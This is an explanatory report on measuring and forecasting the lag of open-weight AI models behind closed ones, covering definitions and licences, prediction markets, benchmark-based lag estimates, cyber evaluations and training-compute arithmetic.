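# Leading indicators and forecasting questions for parity between open-weight and closed AI models

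## What open-weight, closed and parity mean

A trained large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study it or train it further. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access to the models' answers. Since 2023, the best closed models have been better than the best open-weight models most of the time, usually by some months of progress. Forecasters now argue, and sometimes bet, about whether open-weight models will reach parity, meaning that this gap will disappear.

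Parity matters partly because developers have less control over open-weight models. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can filter requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test in which the downloadable model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Parity also matters commercially and politically. The annual State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* treats the release of weights as industrial policy, because a model that anyone can install draws developers towards the company and country that made it.

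### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with the necessary hardware can download and run, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. The hardware requirements can be large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in the usual 16-bit number format and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Even the compressed version is too large for any home computer, though a university or a mid-sized company might be able to run it.

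Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's app or programming interface (API), or cannot use it at all. A model can move from one class to the other, as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro did. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot opened the API on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files, on 4 November. For the twelve days in between, it was a closed model whose weights Moonshot had promised to release. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) nevertheless ranked it as the top open-weight model on 27 October, noting in brackets that the weights were not yet out. Anyone settling a bet on 31 October would have had to decide whether to count a model with promised but unreleased weights as open-weight.

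"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", and its meaning is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The data themselves may stay private where the developer cannot lawfully share them. Few models meet this definition. In slides explaining it, the OSPO Alliance (2025) listed research models such as Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI, but excluded Llama, Mixtral and "many other commercially-produced systems".

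Llama, Meta's model family, has drawn the most criticism because Meta called it open source. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out to request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must begin its name with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans many uses, including military ones, and withholds rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the European Union. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, written about the earlier Llama 3 licences, objects that such terms discriminate against users and restrict fields of endeavour, which seems plainly right by the Initiative's own standard for open source.

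Moonshot started with a more permissive licence and has since tightened its terms. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), for Kimi K2, adds one condition to the permissive MIT software licence. A product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2". A year later, the Kimi K3 licence kept the display rule and added a stricter one. A business that sells access to language models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, pointed out that the company no longer calls the licence a modified MIT one and, to its credit, consistently writes "open weight" rather than "open source".

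Some releases carry almost no conditions. OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work provided they keep the notices. The models are open-weight but don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source, because OpenAI did not publish the training data. A developer can also fully document how it built a model but release it under a restrictive licence.

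For forecasting parity, the most useful definition of open-weight is the broadest, which covers any model whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. Licence conditions on large hosting companies don't make a model less capable. But many people call these models "open source", and if a forecasting question uses that term, a judge who applies the Open Source Initiative's definition would disqualify K3.1 Pro, Llama and gpt-oss. The answer would then depend on training data rather than on whether open-weight models had caught up.

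### Three things "parity" can mean

Parity means that the best open-weight model equals the best closed model on a stated measure at a stated time. The choice of measure matters a lot. In the comparison that Moonshot published with K3.1 Pro, which IT之家 reproduced, the model scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, K3.1 Pro scored 39.4 and Astra 65.8. These four scores can't establish whether the two models are at parity overall.

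"Parity" is ambiguous even after a measure has been chosen. Someone who predicts it may mean that an open-weight model will tie or lead on a particular day, that open-weight models will stay within a stated time lag of the closed frontier, or that an open-weight model will reach a fixed level of ability, however capable closed models are by then. The closed frontier is the best score any released closed model has reached, and the time lag is the number of months since that frontier reached the best open-weight model's current score.

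A fictional year shows how these differ. Suppose the best closed-model score on a test rises from 50 to 60 on 1 January, to 64 on 1 May and to 80 on 1 July. The best open-weight score reaches 58 on 1 March, 65 on 1 June and 72 on 1 December.

| Day | Best closed | Best open-weight | Time lag | Open-weight level or ahead? | Lag under four months? | Open-weight score of 70 reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
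| 15 March | 60 | 58 | 2½ months | No | Yes | No |
| 15 June | 64 | 65 | none | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 December | 80 | 72 | 5½ months | No | No | Yes |

No two rows have the same answers. A commentator who announced parity in June and one who denied it in December could both be right, although the open-weight models improved by seven points in between. The answers aren't wholly independent, because open-weight models that lead have no lag, though they can have a short lag without leading. Reaching a fixed level is separate from both. If open-weight models improve at all, they will eventually pass any modest level, so the only real uncertainty is when. This definition also matters most to someone worried about a particular misuse, who has little reason to care whether a closed model would be more help with it. The State of AI Report used a fixed level when it predicted that an open alternative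 would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests.

The time lag differs from the score gap, which is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. One can change without the other. In the fictional year, the open-weight model is one point ahead on 30 June and fifteen points behind on 1 July, but the time lag on 1 July is still zero because the closed frontier passed 65 only that morning. The score gap then stays at fifteen points until December, while the lag grows by a day every day. This also happens with real models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the engineer Sebastian Raschka found K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the closed frontier on the day of its release and 93 days behind on 3 December, with the same closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, as the reference point both times.

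A gap in points is meaningful only on the test that produced it, while a lag in months can at least be compared across tests. But measuring the lag requires a good record of how past closed models scored on the same test, and the lag changes in jumps because new models come out at intervals. It seems wise to report both, as Epoch AI did in May 2026 when it estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its combined capability index.

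### Leading and lagging indicators

Economists call building permits a leading indicator, because builders apply for them before construction picks up, and unemployment a lagging one, because firms tend to lay people off after business has already slowed. Leaderboard scores are also lagging indicators, because a developer has bought the chips, hired the staff and finished the training long before its model gets a score.

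The candidates for leading indicators are further upstream: the computing power used in the largest open-weight training runs, the time open-weight developers take to reproduce a new technique, how often they release models, and where experienced researchers go to work. Each has a plausible mechanism behind it but no long record. Building permits have a record covering decades of booms and recessions, while open-weight and closed language models have competed for only a few years. The case for any of these indicators therefore has to rest more on its mechanism than on past success.

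A lab's promise to release a model's weights is also a leading indicator, though a small one. Moonshot made such a promise when it launched K3.1 Pro on its API in October, and anyone who believed it knew roughly where the best open-weight score would stand in November.

### How forecasting platforms and prediction markets work

A forecasting question consists of a claim, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the rules for what counts as yes. The criteria usually name a resolution source, the page or body whose statement decides the answer. Resolution is the step where someone applies the criteria and declares the answer. If events have made the question unanswerable, the platform can annul it and score nobody.

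Metaculus is a forecasting site based on reputation rather than trading. Users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast, roughly a median that gives more weight to recent entries. Scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that the user gave to what actually happened, so users score best on average by entering the probability they believe. A user who believes the chance is *q* and enters *p* has an expected score of *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* equals *q*. For questions about dates, users enter a probability distribution, and a median of 2029 means that the community thinks the event is as likely to come before that point as after it.

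On a prediction market, people instead trade contracts, such as one that pays $1 if an open-weight model tops some leaderboard on 31 December and nothing otherwise. If the price is 20 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 35% expects to make 15 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 10% sells. This is why people read a price of 20 cents as a probability of about 20%.

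A market price only approximates a probability. Fees distort it, and in a thinly traded market one stubborn trader can set it. Long deadlines also distort it. A trader who is sure that an event won't happen within two years can pay 95 cents for the "no" side and collect $1, a return of about 2.6% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, she may well earn more from a savings account. The "yes" price of an unlikely, distant event can therefore stay above the probability that anyone assigns to it.

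Manifold uses play money. Any user can write a question there, and the same user usually decides how it resolves, so the site covers new topics quickly but settles questions with uneven care. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Polymarket leaves most settlements to a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, others can challenge it, and holders of UMA's digital token vote on the challenged cases. Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and it settles contracts itself using the source named in its rules.

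On all four, people forecast how a question will resolve, which is not quite the same as forecasting what will happen in the world. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026 to base 60% of it on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. A contract on "a gap under five points" could have flipped from yes to no that day because of an editorial decision.

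### Who makes the leading models in late 2026

A few American companies make the leading closed models, but their order depends on the ranking used. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon sixth with 50. Arena ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. In its standings for 16 to 22 November, Google held the first three places, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, Anthropic held the rest of the top ten, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026).

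Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies: Moonshot with Kimi, Z.ai with GLM, DeepSeek, and Alibaba with Qwen. Among models whose weights were actually out on 27 October, Artificial Analysis had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 in front. Raschka's comparison of 3 December, on a different index from the same firm, put K3.1 Pro at the head of the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Arena the older Kimi K3 stood 22nd and K3.1 Pro 29th, though their margins of error overlap. (The Chinese models that IT之家 picks out from the Arena table are a group by country, and a place among them doesn't establish that anyone can download the model.)

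Companies outside China also release open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro. Raschka's list also includes Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which trailed the closed frontier by 175 days at release.

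## Measuring the gap today

Estimates made in 2026 of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to about ten. Most cover the same few models, so the estimates differ mainly because people used different tests and measured the lag from different starting points. A forecaster has to choose the tests and the starting point first, because a three-month lag and an eight-month lag imply quite different probabilities of parity within a year.

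The procedure itself is simple:

1. Pick a measure, and find a table that gives scores and release dates for both closed and open-weight models.
2. List the closed models by release date and keep only those that beat every closed model before them. This list is the record of the closed frontier.
3. Take the highest-scoring open-weight model available on the day in question.
4. Find the first closed model on the list that scored higher, and count the days since its release. That is the time lag.

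Step 4 causes most of the trouble, because people count from different closed models and treat near-ties differently.

### One lag worked out by hand

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a table of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number. GPT-5 scored exactly 150, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6.

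GPT-5 was the highest-scoring closed model from 7 August 2025 until 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scores about 153.5, which makes it the first closed model to score above Kimi K2.6. It came out 153 days, or five months, before 20 April 2026. The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.7, so the score gap was 6.1 points.

Counting instead from the release of GPT-5, the last leader that Kimi K2.6 beat, gives a gap of 256 days. But ECI scores are only estimates, and a difference of 1.9 points arguably doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro is better than Kimi K2.6. If scores within two points are treated as ties, the gap starts with the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. If the margin is three points, GPT-5.2 is also a tie, and the gap starts with the release of GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February.

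| Rule | Clock starts | Lag of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Last closed leader it beat | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
| First closed model above it | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| Same, but scores within two points are ties | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 130 days |
| Same, but scores within three points are ties | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 74 days |

The 256-day figure is hard to defend as a lag. Until 18 November, every closed model scored below Kimi K2.6's 151.6, so Kimi K2.6 would have led the field then, and it makes little sense to count those months as time spent behind. Counting from the release of the first closed model that scored higher avoids this problem, but it makes the lag sensitive to tiny differences in score. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, scored 149.94, which is 0.06 points below GPT-5, so its lag is 243 days. Another tenth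 of a point would have put it above GPT-5 and cut the lag to 140 days. No benchmark can measure a model to a tenth of a point, which is the best argument for allowing some kind of tie between close scores.

### Epoch's average for early 2026

A single release day is also a poor basis for a forecast, because the lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out. If nothing better had followed Kimi K2.6, its 153-day lag would have grown to 191 days by 28 May. Epoch AI therefore averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it compared the available open-weight model that had the highest ECI score to the models that had previously led the index.

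To allow for error in the scores, Epoch bootstrapped the index, resampling the benchmark results with replacement and refitting the index many times. The open-weight model counted as having caught up with a past leader if it scored higher than that leader in at least 5% of the refitted indexes. The lag on a given day was the time since a model it had caught up with last held the lead.

Comparing the two models within the same refitted index shows how often one scores higher than the other, which can't be calculated from the published intervals alone. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the one for GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model that scores nearly eight points higher, runs from 155.8 to 167.5. The overlap between these intervals is not enough to call the models tied, because much of the uncertainty is probably shared. A draw of benchmarks that raises one score tends to raise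 the other.

The average lag was four months. The 5% rule is generous to open-weight models, since one that loses 95 out of 100 comparisons still counts as matching the closed model. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed model, the average rose to six months. Six months is the better starting point for most forecasting questions, because whoever resolves them normally compares two published scores and ignores their margins of error.

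The average score gap over the same days was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch's trend estimates, which have the closed frontier rising by 14 to 15 points a year, allow a rough check on the lag. At that speed, 8 points take between six and seven months. This agrees with the strict figure rather than the four-month headline, as expected, because neither the strict figure nor the score gap makes any allowance for ties. The result depends on the assumed speed, however. Between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro a year later, the leading score in Epoch's table rose by only about 12 points, and at that speed 8 points would take eight months.

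An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months. There is little evidence that the gap has widened since then. The earlier figure was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, so the newer estimate of four months is well within that range. Epoch also changed how it averaged the lag. The newer estimate averages across days, while the October one averaged across score levels, measuring how much later open-weight models reached each level that both sides had reached. The lag also varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

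Old scores also change. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the October table and 147 in the May one, because Epoch refits the index as results come in and had also changed how it combines a model's different settings. Comparisons should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index.

### Counting threshold crossings

A combined index doesn't show which tests an open-weight model has caught up on, so another method measures the gap one benchmark at a time. The analyst sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. If one pair of models accounts for several thresholds on a benchmark,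 the pair counts only once.

On 17 benchmarks, with about 110 usable crossings, this method gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks in 2026 and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions the developers can't see. In both groups the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence for the trend. The figures depend partly on judgement, because no benchmark has been run on every model and someone has to decide each time whether an untested model would have crossed first. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of those judgements, and people overruled it in some cases.

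These lags aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. A threshold that an open-weight model has just crossed lies at or below its score, so the lag can be measured from a closed model that it has already overtaken. On ECI, Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to pass 150 points. A threshold at 150 would give a lag of 256 days, measured from GPT-5, but a threshold at 151 would give 153 days, measured from Gemini 3 Pro. An open-weight model that passes several old thresholds at once will therefore produce some lags much longer than its own distance from the frontier. By this method, Kimi K2.5 closed one gap of about ten months, although it was less than ten months behind.

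Each crossing also has two dates, when the gap opened and when it closed, and an analyst can record the gap under either. R1, for example, closed a 4.3-month gap that opened in September 2024 and closed in January 2025. Recording gaps by closing date gives the backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago closed models were where open-weight models are now. Recording them by opening date gives the forward-looking gap, which measures how long open-weight models will take to reach today's closed models. Forecasters usually want the forward-looking gap, but only the backward-looking gap is known, because many of today's gaps are still open.

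Ignoring unfinished gaps can make recent gaps look too short. Suppose a closed model crosses four thresholds in January, and by December open-weight models have crossed two of them, one after four months and the other after seven. The finished gaps average five and a half months, but the two unfinished ones are already eleven months old. The problem arises whenever an analyst groups gaps by the date they began, because only the shortest recent gaps have had time to end. Grouping them by the date they ended avoids this and makes the present figure comparable with past ones, but it doesn't show how long the unfinished gaps will last.

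Two other problems probably make the measured gap too long. First, every score contains some luck, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than the rest to have scored above its true ability (economists call this the winner's curse). Evaluators tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early crossing. Second, people who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a developer who might train on them, so they often use open-weight models hosted by third-party companies that promise to keep no data. These companies sometimes run a model with small faults that lower its scores. This affects private benchmarks most, so it could in principle explain part of the difference between four to six months and eight to ten.

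### Why private tests show a larger gap

The usual explanation for that difference is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests or fail to keep the test questions out of the training data. Epoch AI gives heavier tuning as a plausible reason why its own estimate of the lag may be too short, since ECI is based on public benchmark results.

Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, help to separate this explanation from the hosting one. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips under its own control, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing the company's published score on one benchmark. Faulty third-party hosting therefore can't explain the results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus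 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set of benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The difference arises on private tests such as PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% there, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97%, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 92%. Leaked questions may be one reason, but strong models also solve nearly all the mathematics problems, so the set can't separate them. Public questions don't ensure a high score either, since V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's hacking challenges, which CAISI describes as public. The published tests on which open-weight models do best seem to be partly covered by their training data and partly too easy.

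To combine the tests, CAISI used item response theory, which examiners developed for comparing students who sit different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and that 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, which is a large difference for an eight-month lag.

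CAISI is a US government body and may have an interest in finding Chinese models behind, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek picked the tests it reported. CAISI also compares American with Chinese models rather than closed with open-weight ones, but this makes little difference at present. Leaving non-Chinese open-weight models out of the threshold analysis barely changes its results back to July 2024.

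CAISI's newer *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a somewhat shorter lag. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and performed overall like GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The gap was again largest on the private test, PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 36 points below GPT-5.5. It scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults to repair.

### Why the Artificial Analysis index gives shorter lags

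The shortest lags come from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a snapshot of the index from 17 June and covers only the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that had beaten every earlier one. Each model's lag is the time since the first closed model with an equal or higher score. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind.

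The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. yaroslavvb measured each lag on release day, when it is smallest, while Epoch's average also includes the days after release, as the leading open-weight model aged. The choice of tests probably matters more. The October rebuild of the index quadrupled the gap in points, as one would expect if earlier versions had made open-weight models look better than they were. A lag measured on the June version is no guide to a question that resolves on the current one.

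The headline index can also show a different trend from its component benchmarks. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis reports. The lag on the headline index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin half-jokingly extended the line to zero. But the average lag across the 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. Dborin works for a company that sells access to models, but others can easily repeat the calculation, and the result is a good reason not to base a forecast on one index alone.

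*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that using one fixed set for all past models is a mistake. The June snapshot shows this problem with models from 2023 and early 2024. Today's tests are so hard for them that their order is mostly noise, and yaroslavvb had to remove one small model by hand because the index wrongly ranked it as the open-weight leader of its day. The lags for the past year or so are therefore more trustworthy than the start of the curve, or any trend that depends on it.

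The newest estimate is still 93 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which also used an Artificial Analysis index. The estimate has grown since the model's release only because time has passed, so people who quote "two months" and "three months" from this series may be referring to the same model.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. The report compares models by the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. From a fit to this data, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. But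 Mozilla is also frank in the report about the gaps that matter to people who want to run models on their own machines. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below.

### Results on hacking and other fields

Governments have measured the lag of open-weight models most carefully in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured for most of 2025.

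The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding one flaw or breaking one cipher, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. UK AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The main one takes 32 steps to complete, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't stay on track through a long task. It also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

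In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI also matched the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. The model therefore has five measured lags within about a month of its release:

| Measure | Closed model it matched | Lag of GLM-5.2 at release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks combined (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
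| Mathematics, science, software and cyber combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated networks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The two institutes name the closed model that GLM-5.2 resembles and measure the lag from its release, while the lag in the first row starts from the first closed model to reach the same score. Even so, most of the spread in lags seems to come from differences between the tasks. The lag was longest on tasks that required the model to sustain a plan over many steps, and shortest on the index.

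The latest estimate of the cyber gap is longer than most of these. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The estimate uses a cyber version of ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch built that index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. The gap may have grown since July, when the estimate was four to seven months, but the tests differ, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

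A jump on the closed side could also have lengthened the gap. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. Such a jump hardly changes the measured lag at first, because the lag is based on the older closed models that open-weight models have already matched. GLM-5.2 could match a model from February and be "four months behind", but, as UK AISI warned, that result doesn't indicate how soon an open-weight model would match the April ones. In July, the joint UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on a test of building attacks against the Chrome browser,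 and that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by a wide margin.

General news coverage that month gave a very different impression. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had nearly erased the American lead, because it placed above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding test, which covers the visible part of websites and apps. Both findings can be true, but the Arena result covers a single skill. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises a comparison by the analyst firm RedMonk in which Kimi K3 came third on SWE-Bench Verified and tenth on the Vals Index, a set of more practical tasks.

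Fields other than coding and hacking have fewer independent measurements. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The test has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so this estimate is imprecise. In the threshold analysis, the gap was larger for reasoning than for other skills, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, and that may be why the gap was larger.

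### Models missing from the tables

All these estimates compare only models that someone has tested. Epoch AI points out that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. If a developer keeps its best model for itself, the estimates understate both the frontier and the lag behind it, by an amount outsiders can't know.

The measured gap can depend heavily on which closed models are counted, even among those that evaluators have been able to test. CAISI's July tables include Mythos Preview as well as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which CAISI describes as publicly released. On the Chrome attack test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The gap is about 36 points with Mythos Preview and 19 without it. A question about released models should exclude a system that only its developer can use, but a question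 about which country or company is ahead should include it.

Missing test results can also make the gap look larger than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought this was probably true of its own chart, because it did not yet have enough results to score some recent open-weight models. Evaluators often need weeks to test a new release, and the lag appears to grow in the meantime because it is still measured from the previous open-weight leader.

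### Which figure to start from

When a question names a leaderboard or an index, the forecaster should run the four steps on its current edition and ignore other estimates. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, the gap in early December was about three months. A private test might show a gap of eight months, but that is irrelevant to how a question about the index resolves, unless the organisation behind the index is about to change its tests.

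Six months is a sensible central estimate of the gap for a question about general ability that names no index. Epoch's strict count and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 both give that figure, using different methods and tests. A range of four to ten months covers most of the other careful estimates. The upper part of that range deserves more weight if the question concerns unfamiliar work, such as a company's own software, because private benchmarks, which show a larger gap than public ones, resemble such work more closely. The gap may well be larger still in real work, since closed developers have more paying customers to learn from, but so far this is a guess.

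Defenders against cyberattacks should start from a lag of six to seven months, the most recent cyber estimate, and treat four months as the cautious case, because preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. The lag runs from the closed model's release, so some of that time may already have passed. If a closed model with a dangerous new skill came out three months ago and the lag is six months, defenders have about three months left before open-weight models catch up, provided the next gap is no shorter than the last.

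Any estimate of the gap also needs updating. Epoch's four-month figure covers the period up to 28 May 2026, before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and several new leading closed models. A forecaster who uses it in December is starting from a figure more than six months old, which is about as long as the lag itself.

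## Compute of the largest open training runs

One candidate leading indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Open-weight models are much further behind in training compute than in benchmark scores. Some leading closed models of 2025 probably took ten to a hundred times as much compute as open-weight models that came out within months and performed about as well. The size of the compute gap is therefore a poor guide to the ability gap, since parity would be years away if compute alone decided ability. A change in the compute gap could still be informative.

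### Estimating the compute of a run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training it predicts one token after another, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more likely. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives the usual formula:

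training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts. The layers of such a model contain many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model that uses eight of 384 experts for each token, so only 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active. The rest take up memory but require no arithmetic for that token.

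Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure for K2, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and labels the entry "Confident". Using K2's total parameter count instead of the active count would give 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times too much. Headlines about large models usually quote the total, which is a bad guide to compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has about a thirtieth of K2's total parameters, but all of them are active, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice K2's.

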